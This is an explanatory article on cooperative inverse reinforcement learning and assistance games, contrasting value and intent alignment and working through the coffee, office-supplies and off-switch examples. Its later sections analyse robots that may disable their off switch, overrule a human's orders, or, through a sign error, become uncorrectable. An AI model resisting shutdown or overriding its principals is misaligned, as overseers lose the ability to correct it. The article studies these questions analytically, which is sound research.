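# Whether cooperative inverse reinforcement learning formalizes value alignment or intent alignment

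## The two kinds of alignment and the question about assistance games

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working together on a task when only the person knows what counts as success. The machine receives the same reward as the person, so it has a reason to find out what the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) offered the model as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, which is roughly the problem of giving a machine the right objective. Researchers now usually call such a model an assistance game. The newer name, used in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), suggests the more modest aim of building a machine that helps somebody with what they are doing.

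Some readers take cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a plan for learning everything a person values. Others take it as a simplified model of a machine that is trying to help, which is closer to what people now call intent alignment. They disagree partly about the model and partly about what the terms mean.

### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

A reward function assigns a number to each thing that can happen, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and reinforcement learning searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. If the designer writes down the wrong function, that policy can do something the designer doesn't want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by endlessly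 dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) goes in the other direction. It starts from behaviour and infers the reward function behind it, a problem that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out for the case where the behaviour is optimal. Suppose a kitchen robot watches a woman in the morning and does not know whether she wants coffee or tea. Its prior belief, the one it holds before she does anything, is 50 percent for each. She fills the kettle. Both drinks need hot water, so the belief stays where it was. Then she reaches for the coffee grinder. If the robot assumes that a person who wants coffee does this nine times in ten, and a person who wants tea one time in ten (the tea tin is behind it), Bayes' rule gives its posterior belief, the one it holds after seeing the evidence:

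P(coffee | grinder) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The prior matters a good deal. A robot that started out 90 percent sure the person wanted tea would be only 50 percent sure after seeing the same hand on the same grinder.

The hidden quantity is usually written θ (theta). It is the reward parameter, which determines the person's reward function, and here it has two possible values. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use a game of the same size, in which θ determines which of two Tetris shapes a person wants to build from blocks. Both shapes begin with one block, so the robot learns nothing from the first block, just as it learns nothing from the kettle.

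The figures of nine in ten and one in ten are an assumption about how a person's behaviour depends on that person's reward function, which is to say a human model. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) treats an IRL problem as incomplete until somebody supplies one. The simplest human model has the person always choosing the best action. A common and more forgiving one lets people slip:

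P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a; θ))

Here Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always picking the best one.

Even a correct human model does not determine the reward function. Ng and Russell found that a large set of reward functions typically makes the same behaviour optimal. This set always includes the function that gives zero for everything, which makes every policy optimal. The woman in the kitchen may drink coffee for the taste, for the caffeine, or for ten minutes alone with a hot mug. These three reward functions fit her behaviour equally well on ordinary mornings, and the difference only matters when the coffee has run out and the robot has to choose a substitute. A recent review, *Dynamic Discrete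 Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still calls the problem ill-posed for this reason. Faster computers will not solve it, because the behaviour does not contain the missing information.

### Value alignment

Value alignment means that the machine pursues what the human, or humanity, values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that a helpful and safe autonomous system has to "align its values with those of the humans in its environment", and that its actions should help to maximize value for them. The first condition concerns the machine's values and the second concerns the effects of its actions, so a clumsy machine could meet the first and fail the second.

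The term has not become more precise with use. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most of them never define values and use "preferences" in their place. They began scoring whether a paper defined the word only after a first pass, because so few papers did. They built their sample from four much-cited papers on training AI systems with human feedback, so it is weaker evidence about robotics or game theory. Still, they cite the 2016 CIRL paper for the assumption, common in this literature, that a machine can learn people's values by observing their behaviour.

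Another habit is to treat values and intentions as interchangeable. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, gives the common description of the problem as making AI systems act in accordance with "human intentions or values", but the two can conflict. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) borrows a longer list of possible targets from Iason Gabriel, who separated instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Suppose someone asks for a third coffee at ten at night. That is her instruction, but she intends to finish a piece of work, she prefers coffee to tea, it is in her interest to sleep, and she may value her health above the deadline, so no response can satisfy all five. The same paper describes CIRL as a way of learning an uncertain target without fixing it in advance, and objects that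 behaviour is incomplete evidence about both intentions and values.

### Intent alignment, apples and oranges

Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) proposed a deliberately narrower definition, under which an AI system A is aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Christiano called this "alignment", and the name "intent alignment" came later. "Intent" refers to the machine's intent, though the phrase is easily misread as "alignment with what humans intend".

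His comparison is with a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants. Such an assistant can misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or not know H well enough to see that a side effect is a bad one. The assistant can even build an unaligned AI while attempting to build an aligned one. None of this counts against alignment in Christiano's sense, because he uses the word for the assistant's motives and not for knowledge or ability. An assistant who learns more about H becomes a better assistant and is no more aligned than before. (Christiano had earlier used "the alignment problem" for building systems that share human preferences or values, including the work of clarifying what those are. So a reader can find both kinds of alignment under one word in one author.)

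Christiano illustrates his definition with an example in which A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. He still calls A aligned, because he intends the definition *de dicto* and not *de re*.

Michael Nelson (2019), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction*, introduces the distinction with W. V. Quine's sentence "Ralph believes that someone is a spy." On the de dicto reading, Ralph believes that there are spies, as most people do. On the de re reading, there is a particular person whom Ralph believes to be a spy. One of the several versions of the distinction Nelson describes works as a test. Replacing one expression for a thing with another expression for the same thing keeps a de re sentence true but can make a true de dicto sentence false. In the shop, "what H wants" and "buying oranges" refer to the same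 act, yet "A is trying to do what H wants" is true and "A is trying to buy oranges" is false. A's aim therefore matches H's wants only de dicto, under the description "whatever H wants".

The reverse case is also possible. Suppose a machine has "fetch oranges" built in as its goal. As long as H likes oranges, the machine is trying to do what H wants, so the de re reading is true. If H stops liking oranges, the machine will keep fetching them. On Christiano's definition, the machine is not aligned even while H likes oranges.

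Christiano granted that a broader definition, or the de re reading, would also be defensible. He preferred his own because the broader ones include subproblems that he thought were much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques. On his account, an aligned machine should decide whether to ask H about the fruit by weighing how much the choice matters, how confident it already is, and how annoying the question would be. He called his definition extremely imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. Equating a system's motives with the objective that shaped it seems to be a mistake, since evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness and people do not, on the whole, aim at that. He thought "what H wants" was even more problematic.

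### Ambitious and narrow value learning

A machine that tries to do what H wants may need to know very little about H or a great deal. Christiano had already written about this in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* (4 October 2015), where he described two ends of a spectrum of ways to interpret the goal of a system that learns what a person wants and helps them get it.

At the ambitious end, the machine learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to act on them without further guidance. It could go on pursuing the person's goals if they died tomorrow, or rebuild the kind of civilization people would want if humanity disappeared. It might spend months or years on subgoals quite unlike the person's own because it judged that these served the person's real ends better. At the narrow end, the machine learns the person's current subgoals and instrumental values (things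 the person wants as a means to something else). For example, it learns that someone is trying to make an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a bug without introducing new ones. It may correct errors, but only those the person would recognize as errors.

Christiano found the ambitious version attractive in theory but very hard. It requires answers to questions on which people are unsure or inconsistent, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, and it has to extend those answers to population ethics and to technologies nobody has seen. He doubted that "what I want" has a single meaning in many of these cases, and he did not see how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power. The narrow version looked tractable to him, but it may not be enough, since people will eventually want machines to make plans far better than human ones,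 and such plans go well beyond fixing recognizable mistakes.

He answered that some narrow goals have far-reaching effects. Most people have the instrumental goal of remaining in effective control of their AI systems, and a machine could learn that goal and pursue it with all its ingenuity without any theory of the good life. A machine might also learn enough about people's short-term aims to help them deliberate with fewer errors. Or people with good narrow assistants might be able to form and carry out very sophisticated plans. These are plausibility arguments without experimental support, and Christiano wrote that the relationship between narrow value learning and the control of superintelligent systems was not yet well understood.

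Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, reposted the essay in a sequence on value learning, where he also gave "narrow" a different definition. *What is narrow value learning?* (2019) defines narrow value learning as producing the behaviour that people want in some limited domain, with no expectation that it will carry over to novel circumstances. Christiano had separated narrow from ambitious value learning by whether the goals being learned are instrumental or long-term. Because Shah's definition depends on the domain instead, he could rank systems by how general their domain is, from one that works out what food somebody likes to one that determines their life goals and helps them succeed. A system that behaved well on all possible inputs would come close to ambitious value learning.

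Some cases are narrow under one definition but not the other. If a robot learns that its owner hates interruptions in every room and during every job, it has learned an instrumental value, which Christiano counts as narrow, but that value covers a broad domain. A commenter on Shah's essay also noted that plain imitation of a person's actions counts as narrow value learning for Shah but not for Christiano. Shah replied that he had used "narrow" this way on purpose and that both definitions referred to the same thing, since a good enough imitator would have to learn instrumental goals anyway. He also judged that nearly all work on preference learning, including most work on IRL, aims at narrow value learning. So having "inverse reinforcement learning" in its name does not make CIRL a plan for ambitious value learning.

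### What the robot aims at, and what θ contains

Intent alignment concerns what a machine is trying to do, while "ambitious" and "narrow" describe how much it has to learn. A robot that knows only how its owner takes her coffee can still be trying to do what she wants, and a machine with a complete and accurate picture of her values can use it to sell her things. The question of whether CIRL formalizes value alignment or intent alignment therefore combines two questions.

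Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot in the game the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human, whatever that reward turns out to be. They did not want the robot to adopt human tastes. A robot that watches people in the morning should learn that they want coffee without coming to want coffee itself. This objective seems to match Christiano's de dicto aim. But the robot's payoff is the human's actual reward, so a robot that brings apples to someone who loves oranges scores badly however reasonable its guess was, which seems closer to the de re reading. Both readings are reconstructions from the mathematics, since the 2016 paper came before Christiano's definition and does not use his terms.

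The other is how much θ contains. The game's definition allows any set of possible reward parameters, and the equations are the same whether θ encodes a choice between coffee and tea or everything a person would want for the next thousand years. Researchers have mostly kept the set very small. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier games had around ten possible values of θ or fewer, while its own environment, a building game in the style of Minecraft, has about 10^400. Deciding between two block shapes takes one yes-or-no answer, while singling out one value among 10^400 takes about 1,330. The count alone doesn't make a game ambitious, though, because all of those values describe things somebody might want to build out of blocks, and none of them bears on how to weigh one person's welfare against another's.

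## The 2016 game and what its authors said it formalized

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define CIRL as a two-player Markov game with identical payoffs, played by a human and a robot. In a Markov game, the next state of the world depends only on the current state and the current actions. "Identical payoffs" means both players receive the same reward at every step. The definition has eight pieces and covers both a choice between two drinks and a choice among 10^400 buildings. The table lists the pieces, with the coffee-or-tea kitchen as the example.

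| Piece | What it is | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | What is on the counter, in the kettle and in the mug |
| Aᴴ | The human's actions | Fill the kettle, reach for the grinder, reach for the tea tin |
| Aᴿ | The robot's actions | Fetch the beans, fetch the tea, wait |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | A full kettle on a hot stove will probably boil |
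| Θ | The possible reward parameters | Coffee, tea |
| R | The reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ | 1 when she gets the drink that θ names, otherwise 0 |
| P₀ | The prior over the first state and θ together | A clear counter, and 50 percent for each drink |
| γ | The discount factor, from 0 to 1 | At 0.9, a drink ten steps from now counts for about a third of a drink now |

Play begins with a random draw of the first state and θ from P₀. The human observes θ and the robot does not, although both know P₀. At each step both players look at the current state and choose an action. Both receive the reward, each sees what the other did, and the world moves to its next state. A pair of policies, one for each player, has a value:

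V = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

This is the total reward the pair can expect, with later rewards counting for less. An optimal pair makes V as large as possible.

The robot receives the reward but never observes it, and its policy can use only the states and actions so far. If it could observe the reward, it would learn whether the human wants coffee from the first mug it delivered and would have little left to infer. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the same four researchers, describes the robot as maximizing an "uncertain and unobserved reward signal."

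Fern and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar model, the hidden-goal Markov decision process, in which an assistant infers a user's goal and helps the user reach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat it as a special case of CIRL in which θ encodes a goal state. The main difference is that Fern and colleagues modelled the user as part of the environment, so the user does not adapt to the assistant. In CIRL the human is a player and can choose actions to inform the robot. Because the two share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without the designer having to write either behavior into the reward function.

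### Learning about coffee without wanting it

A simpler plan is for the robot to infer the human's reward function by IRL and then pursue it as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in this plan, the obvious one being that the robot would acquire the human's tastes ("we don't want the robot to want coffee!"). Giving the robot the fixed objective of optimizing the human's reward removes this flaw, because learning makes the robot better at that objective and never replaces it.

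Hadfield-Menell explained the problem in a podcast interview with Filan (2021). If a robot watches someone get up, wash and fetch a coffee, and then naively optimizes the reward function it has inferred, it will wash its own face and try to drink coffee. A robot that plays CIRL well watches the same routine and has the coffee ready the next morning while the person is still washing.

IRL and CIRL differ in whom the reward function is about. IRL usually recovers the function from the demonstrator's own point of view, where the rewarded event is "I drink coffee", so a robot given that function is rewarded for drinking coffee itself. In CIRL, the state describes a world containing both players, and both receive the same reward when the human has coffee, whoever made it. Hadfield-Menell called this change a minor tweak and said nobody would lose sleep over it.

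The fixed objective also affects how the robot uses later evidence. A machine that had settled on "she gets coffee" as its final goal, like the one with "fetch oranges" built in, would have no reason to revise that goal if she reached for the tea tin the next day. The CIRL robot has to treat the tin as evidence about what its goal requires.

The less obvious flaw in the simple plan is that IRL assumes the person acts efficiently, as if nobody were watching. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher would show where the spare beans are and explain what happens to a pot left on the hot plate, and a good pupil would ask about the button with the steam symbol. The standard IRL set-up doesn't allow for this kind of teaching and questioning, but both can be part of an optimal pair of policies in CIRL.

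### One decision-maker in place of two

Planning for two players with private information is very hard in general, because each player has to track what the other may have seen and what the other believes about that. The general problem is called a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, and the known methods for solving it take doubly exponential time. CIRL avoids most of this difficulty because the only private information is θ, which the human learns at the start. Both players observe everything that happens after that.

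Theorem 1 in the 2016 paper uses this to turn the game into a problem with a single decision-maker, using a construction from Nayyar and colleagues. The construction adds a coordinator that sees the states and both players' actions but not θ. At every step the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a table with one action for each possible θ. In the kitchen the table might read "if you want coffee, reach for the grinder; if you want tea, reach for the tin." The human takes the action listed for her θ. The coordinator sees that action, updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule, and writes the next table.

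The coordinator faces an ordinary single-agent problem under uncertainty, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Its hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so there are |S| · |Θ| hidden states. A kitchen with 12 states and two possible drinks has 24 hidden states. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), shows that this simplification does not rule out any good plans. The coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies by handing out the tables that the human's policy implies, and the two players can reproduce any coordinator because each can work out its next instruction.

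Corollary 1 follows from this and concerns what the robot has to remember. In any POMDP, an optimal policy needs only the current belief about the hidden state. Here only θ is uncertain, because both players can see s, and the coordinator knows as much about θ as the robot does. So there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's action depends only on the current state and its belief about θ, while the human's action depends on both of these and on θ itself. If she fills the kettle first on one morning and takes down a mug first on another, but both mornings lead to the same state and the same belief, the robot can do the same thing next.

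The construction also turns the human model from an assumption about behavior into the human's half of the plan. In the IRL calculation for the kitchen, the robot had to assume that a person who wants coffee reaches for the grinder nine times in ten. The coordinator needs no such assumption, because it wrote the table. If the table assigns the grinder to coffee and the tin to tea, one reach for the grinder makes it certain that the person wants coffee.

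That also limits the theorem as a guide to building machines, since nobody can give a real person such a table. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called it "clearly infeasible" to program both players with an agreed policy, though they thought the results might help train people to teach better. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which proposes a different research programme for learning reward functions from users, also objects that designers cannot prescribe exactly how a user should interact with an agent, so computing the optimal solution is not realistic.

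The computation also remains heavy. One "action" of the coordinator combines a robot action with a whole table for the human, so there are |Aᴿ| · |Aᴴ|^|Θ| possibilities at each step. Hadfield-Menell works through a cooking game with four actions for each player and two possible recipes, which gives 4 × 4² = 64 (the thesis prints 32, apparently a slip). With ten recipes there would be more than four million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents a way to avoid searching them all. The human knows θ and can see everything else, so for any plan the robot might follow, an algorithm can compute her best reply and discard every other table. The method solved larger games than before, but the paper still describes real-world value alignment as far off.

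### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game with two moves to show why a human should sometimes teach and not simply do what is best for her at that moment. The human and the robot make office supplies. The reward parameter θ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the human's relative preference for paperclips, and *p* paperclips and *q* staples are worth

θp + (1 − θ)q

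The human values only paperclips at θ = 1, only staples at θ = 0, and both equally at θ = 0.5. The robot starts with a uniform prior over θ. The human moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot sees this choice and can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, after which the game ends.

Since the robot will learn nothing more after its own move, its best choice is to act as if θ were the average of the values it still thinks possible (Theorem 2 in the paper). If it believes θ is between 0 and 1/3, with all values equally likely, it acts as if θ were 1/6 and makes 90 staples.

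An expert demonstrator, in the sense that IRL assumes, takes whatever gives her the most reward on her own turn. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. The robot infers which side of 0.5 she is on and makes 90 of the same item. Together they produce 92 of whichever item she prefers, and averaging over θ gives

92 × ∫ max(θ, 1 − θ) dθ = 92 × 3/4 = 69

This is a poor result for someone who hardly cares which item she gets. Take θ = 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each item is worth 1, so the expert makes two staples. The robot then makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her, when 50 of each would be worth 50. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn but shows the robot that she would prefer 50 of each, and so gains 4.1 on the robot's turn.

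In the best joint plan, one of each therefore means "I am nearly indifferent." With this signal the pair produces 51 of each item, worth 51 whatever θ is. Without it the pair produces 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ), or 92 paperclips, worth 92θ. The signal is better when both of these amounts are below 51, which is the case when θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. The 2016 paper gives the same interval, and the thesis derives it. The average gain over the expert is the area of two small triangles, each 5/92 wide and 5 high:

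2 × ½ × 5/92 × 5 = 25/92 ≈ 0.27

So the expected total rises from 69 to about 69.27. These totals are not in the paper, but they follow from its rules by integrating over θ.

| What the robot knows when it moves | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Only the prior, so it makes 50 of each | 51.5 |
| What an expert made | 69 |
| What a teacher made, under the best joint plan | about 69.27 |
| θ itself | about 69.28 |

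Almost all of the benefit in this game comes from the robot watching the human, even without teaching. Teaching adds 0.4 percent to the total, which closes nearly all of the remaining gap. That is enough for Theorem 3, which claims only that in some games expert demonstration is not the human's best response to a robot that uses IRL.

A simulation in the same paper indicates how large the effect can be. A demonstrator steers a robot around a grid with areas of higher and lower reward, and the robot then navigates on its own from a random starting point. An expert demonstrator goes straight to the best area and stays there, while a teaching demonstrator, following an approximate rule, also visits the other good areas. Over 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, Hadfield-Menell reports that teaching cut the average regret (the reward lost by acting on the inferred parameter instead of the true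 one) from 11.3 to 0.2 when the reward depended on three features, and from 16.1 to 4.3 when it depended on ten. The demonstrators were simulated, so the experiment shows what an ideal teacher could achieve and is no evidence that people teach this way.

The office game also shows how little the robot has to know. Under the optimal joint plan, a robot that sees two staples learns only that θ is below 41/92. It then acts as if θ were about 0.22 and never learns more, so it behaves just like a machine built with that preference. Whether the robot serves her reward or a fixed preference of its own can affect its behavior only while it can still learn something. This matters for whether it will let her switch it off, the subject of *The Off-Switch Game*.

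### What the authors said they had formalized

In this example, θ is a preference about office supplies, but the definition does not restrict Θ. The mathematics therefore cannot show which kind of alignment the authors had in mind, and what they wrote about it is better evidence.

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offered CIRL as "a formal definition of the value alignment problem". They closed with the hope of machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along", but the paper contains no proof of this. Its theorems concern how to compute optimal pairs of policies and why expert demonstrations can fall short. Two later papers also describe CIRL as a formalization of value alignment. *The Off-Switch Game* defines value alignment as one actor aligning its value function with another's, and *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), which shares authors with the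 2016 paper, describes Θ as the set of possible objectives.

Hadfield-Menell soon began to write about intentions as well as values. In the abstract for a February 2017 talk in Cambridge, he wrote that autonomous systems should pursue the objectives "that their designers and users intend", and called this the crux of the value alignment problem. In his thesis, he referred to the "true, unobserved, intended goal" of the principal, the person for whom the system acts. Introducing him in 2021, Filan described the research problem as designing algorithms that learn and pursue "the intended goal" of users, designers and society. That phrase is Filan's, but it is probably close to how Hadfield-Menell described his own work, since almost the same words appear in the notes to an earlier podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences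 with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018).

An "intended goal" is what the human means the machine to do, while Christiano's definition is about what the machine is trying to do, so the phrase does not mark a move from value alignment to intent alignment. The 2017 abstract also describes value alignment as working out another agent's preferences and choosing actions in accordance with them, which takes knowledge as well as good motives. An assistant who tries to buy what someone wants, but buys apples when that person prefers oranges, is aligned by Christiano's definition but not by the abstract's.

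The change of wording affects how large one expects θ to be. The designer of a vacuum robot intends it to produce a clean floor, and most of what she values has nothing to do with that. But Hadfield-Menell did not use "intended" to mark off a smaller problem. He kept the name "value alignment" throughout, and in the abstract he moved from intended objectives to preferences within two sentences. He probably used the words more or less interchangeably, as much of the field does.

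Hadfield-Menell was more definite when interviewers asked him what θ stands for. In the Future of Life Institute's *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019), he said that conversations with philosophers had led him to think of θ as closer to welfare in moral philosophy, which might plausibly stay fixed, than to what people usually mean by preferences. In the same answer he described θ as an encoding of "what you would like the system to do, in general". These descriptions differ, because a person may well want a system to do something that is bad for her. The game is compatible with either, since it assumes only that some fixed θ determines the reward.

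By 2021 he saw problems with two ways of interpreting θ. He told Filan that if θ is a welfare function, it is reasonable to treat it as fixed, but its link to behaviour may be extremely complicated, and it is doubtful that anyone observes their own θ at the start of the game. If θ is closer to how a person feels from day to day, the usual assumptions about behaviour are more reasonable, but the assumption that θ never changes is wrong. He pointed to later work with Lawrence Chan that drops the assumption that the human is fully informed. Someone who has never tried tea or coffee has to taste both before her choices are good evidence of what she likes, so a robot that treats her first cup as her considered preference will serve her badly.

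Filan also asked Hadfield-Menell whether CIRL is meant for a specific task, such as designing a good computer processor, or for a machine that learns everything a person cares about. "Actually, I think it's both," Hadfield-Menell answered. He would model the difference by changing the robot's surroundings and abilities, and perhaps the prior, rather than the person's reward function. A robot whose only actions concern circuit design gains nothing by learning how its owner feels about her family, so its best policy is to learn about processors. If the robot may end up in a very broad range of situations, its best policy is to reduce its uncertainty about her objectives in general.

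If θ in the office game also recorded the human's views on population ethics, the best joint plan would stay the same, because none of the robot's three actions bears on those views. A CIRL robot's available actions, as well as the contents of Θ, determine what it has reason to learn. A designer could therefore start from a θ that covers everything a person values and still get a robot with reason to learn only a small part of it. Designers chose the small reward parameters in most of the systems built since then to suit particular tasks.

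In the 2018 interview, Hadfield-Menell called the game an attempt to formalize how a person communicates an objective to a system. A year later he described it as a definition of what it would mean for a human and a robot together to be rational, under the simplest assumptions he could find. He did not present it as a blueprint either time. The thesis calls CIRL the base case of assistance games. He told Filan that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool, and that building current systems as solutions to such games would not by itself meaningfully reduce the existential risk from AI. His reason was that the methods of the time could not track uncertainty about objectives well enough for systems powerful enough to be a threat.

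*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* observes that in CIRL the designer has to specify a prior over reward functions instead of a reward function. This is often easier, since evidence can correct a prior that is somewhat wrong. In the kitchen, a robot that starts out 90 percent sure she wants tea will conclude that she wants coffee after seeing her use the grinder on enough mornings. But if Θ contains only coffee and tea, and she wants cocoa, the robot can never learn that.

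## 2017 onward: when a machine that maximizes human reward accepts being switched off

A machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it can't reach the goal once somebody has turned it off. As Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2016 paper on CIRL, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." In *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 conference paper, Russell, Hadfield-Menell and their co-authors proved that a robot playing CIRL can be an exception. Their robot may let a human switch it off because it treats her command as evidence about θ, not as an order it has to follow.

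In this game θ comes down to a single number U, which is what one particular action of the robot's would be worth to the human. She knows U and the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once, without giving her a chance to stop it (by disabling the switch, for instance). Both players then receive U.
- It can switch itself off, and both receive 0.
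- It can tell her its plan and wait. She then either switches it off, for 0, or lets it go ahead, for U.

Suppose she is rational, so that she lets the robot go ahead when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting then yields U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is max(U, 0). The robot doesn't know which case it is in, so for the robot waiting is worth the average, E[max(U, 0)]. Acting is worth E[U]. Since max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0 in every case, its average is at least as large as both of theirs:

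E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

So waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether U is positive or negative.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example of Russell's in which an AI assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. The assistant thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, all equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, there is a 60 percent chance that she says yes, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. The extra 8 comes from avoiding the bookings she would refuse. Asking is still slightly better for an assistant that is much more confident she would like the hotel. If the range runs from −10 to 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

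The human's "no" is valuable to the robot only because it depends on U. Suppose that lightning, rather than a person, might switch the robot off. If the robot survives with probability *q*, waiting is worth *q*E[U], which can't beat the better of E[U] and 0, so the robot has no reason to take that risk. It can gain by waiting for a person's decision if she knows something about U that it doesn't. A robot that is already certain of U has nothing to learn from her, so it is indifferent between waiting and taking its best action if she is perfectly rational, and it prefers not to wait if she might make a mistake.

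### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch, because the car has a fairly clear idea of what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving.

A small calculation shows where the line falls. (It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an example from the literature.) Let U be +1 with probability *p* and −1 otherwise, and let the human give the wrong answer with probability ε, whichever the case. Then

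act = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

wait = p(1 − ε) − (1 − p)ε = p − ε

Waiting beats acting only while ε is below 1 − p. Since 1 − p is the chance that the robot's own plan is a bad one, the robot leaves the decision to her only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. With an error rate of 5 percent:

| Robot's confidence, p | Act | Wait | Chance the plan is good after she says no | What the robot does |
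|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.32 | Waits |
| 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.63 | Acts |

The fourth column comes from Bayes' rule. At 0.90, a "no" would convince the robot that its plan is probably bad. At 0.97, the robot would still think the plan was probably good after hearing "no", and would assume she had made a mistake. It can work this out in advance, so it doesn't ask. The two thresholds are the same, so the robot waits exactly when a "no" would change its mind about the plan.

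In this illustration the good outcome is as good as the bad one is bad, which is often false. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, found the general rule for any belief about U and any pattern of mistakes. They model a human who errs as a rational human who sometimes has the opposite utility function. It follows from their analysis that waiting beats acting when the harm she can be expected to prevent is greater than the benefit she can be expected to block:

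P(U < 0) × P(she stops it | U < 0) × average loss > P(U ≥ 0) × P(she stops it | U ≥ 0) × average gain

If the bad outcome in the table were −10 instead of −1, the robot that is 97 percent sure would wait rather than act, because waiting would be worth 0.91 and acting 0.67. A robot with accurate beliefs is more willing to accept a veto when a mistake would do more harm.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot less sure of what the human wants gives it more reason to defer to the human but also makes it less useful. The robot is most useful to the human when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. In their simulations, adding doubt beyond that point reduced the robot's usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

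### From one switch to a series of orders

The off-switch game ends after one decision. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a human who gives the robot an order at every step, which the robot may follow or ignore. The robot uses the orders to estimate θ, then does what is best under that estimate.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" (2017) proves that the best possible robot follows every order if and only if the human is rational. If she sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve her own preferences, a robot that always obeys can do no better than she does, while one that infers those preferences (θ) can correct her mistakes. For example, if a woman has ordered coffee on two hundred mornings and then, half asleep, orders tea, an obedient robot makes tea, but a robot that treats the order as more evidence about her preferences may well make coffee.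 That could be what she wants, or it could infuriate her.

In the simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it obeyed the human only when she ordered the best available action. A less rational human eventually gained more from a robot that overruled her, but the robot also took longer to learn what she wanted.

All this assumes that the robot has the right model. When Milli and colleagues removed some of the features that θ depends on, the robot disobeyed more than it should have, and in some cases the human would have been better off with a blindly obedient one. Adding superfluous features made the robot more obedient. As a remedy, the researchers had the robot obey its first ten orders regardless and check whether its model could explain each one on its own. If it often couldn't, the robot concluded that the model was missing something and kept obeying. This robot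 did better than the unmodified one when features were missing and no worse when they weren't. The researchers advised aiming in the long run for robots that decide intelligently when to follow orders, and erring on the side of obedience in the meantime.

### A wrong sign in the reward function

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers errors that a trial period may not catch. A shutdown button is meant for when everything else has failed, so Carey asked what happens when the robot's own reward function has a bug.

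The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10 percent of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so the human can't change its choice by informing it about θ. In 5 percent of all cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1. These cases contribute −2.5 to the expected value, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, the expected value is negative however well the human plays.

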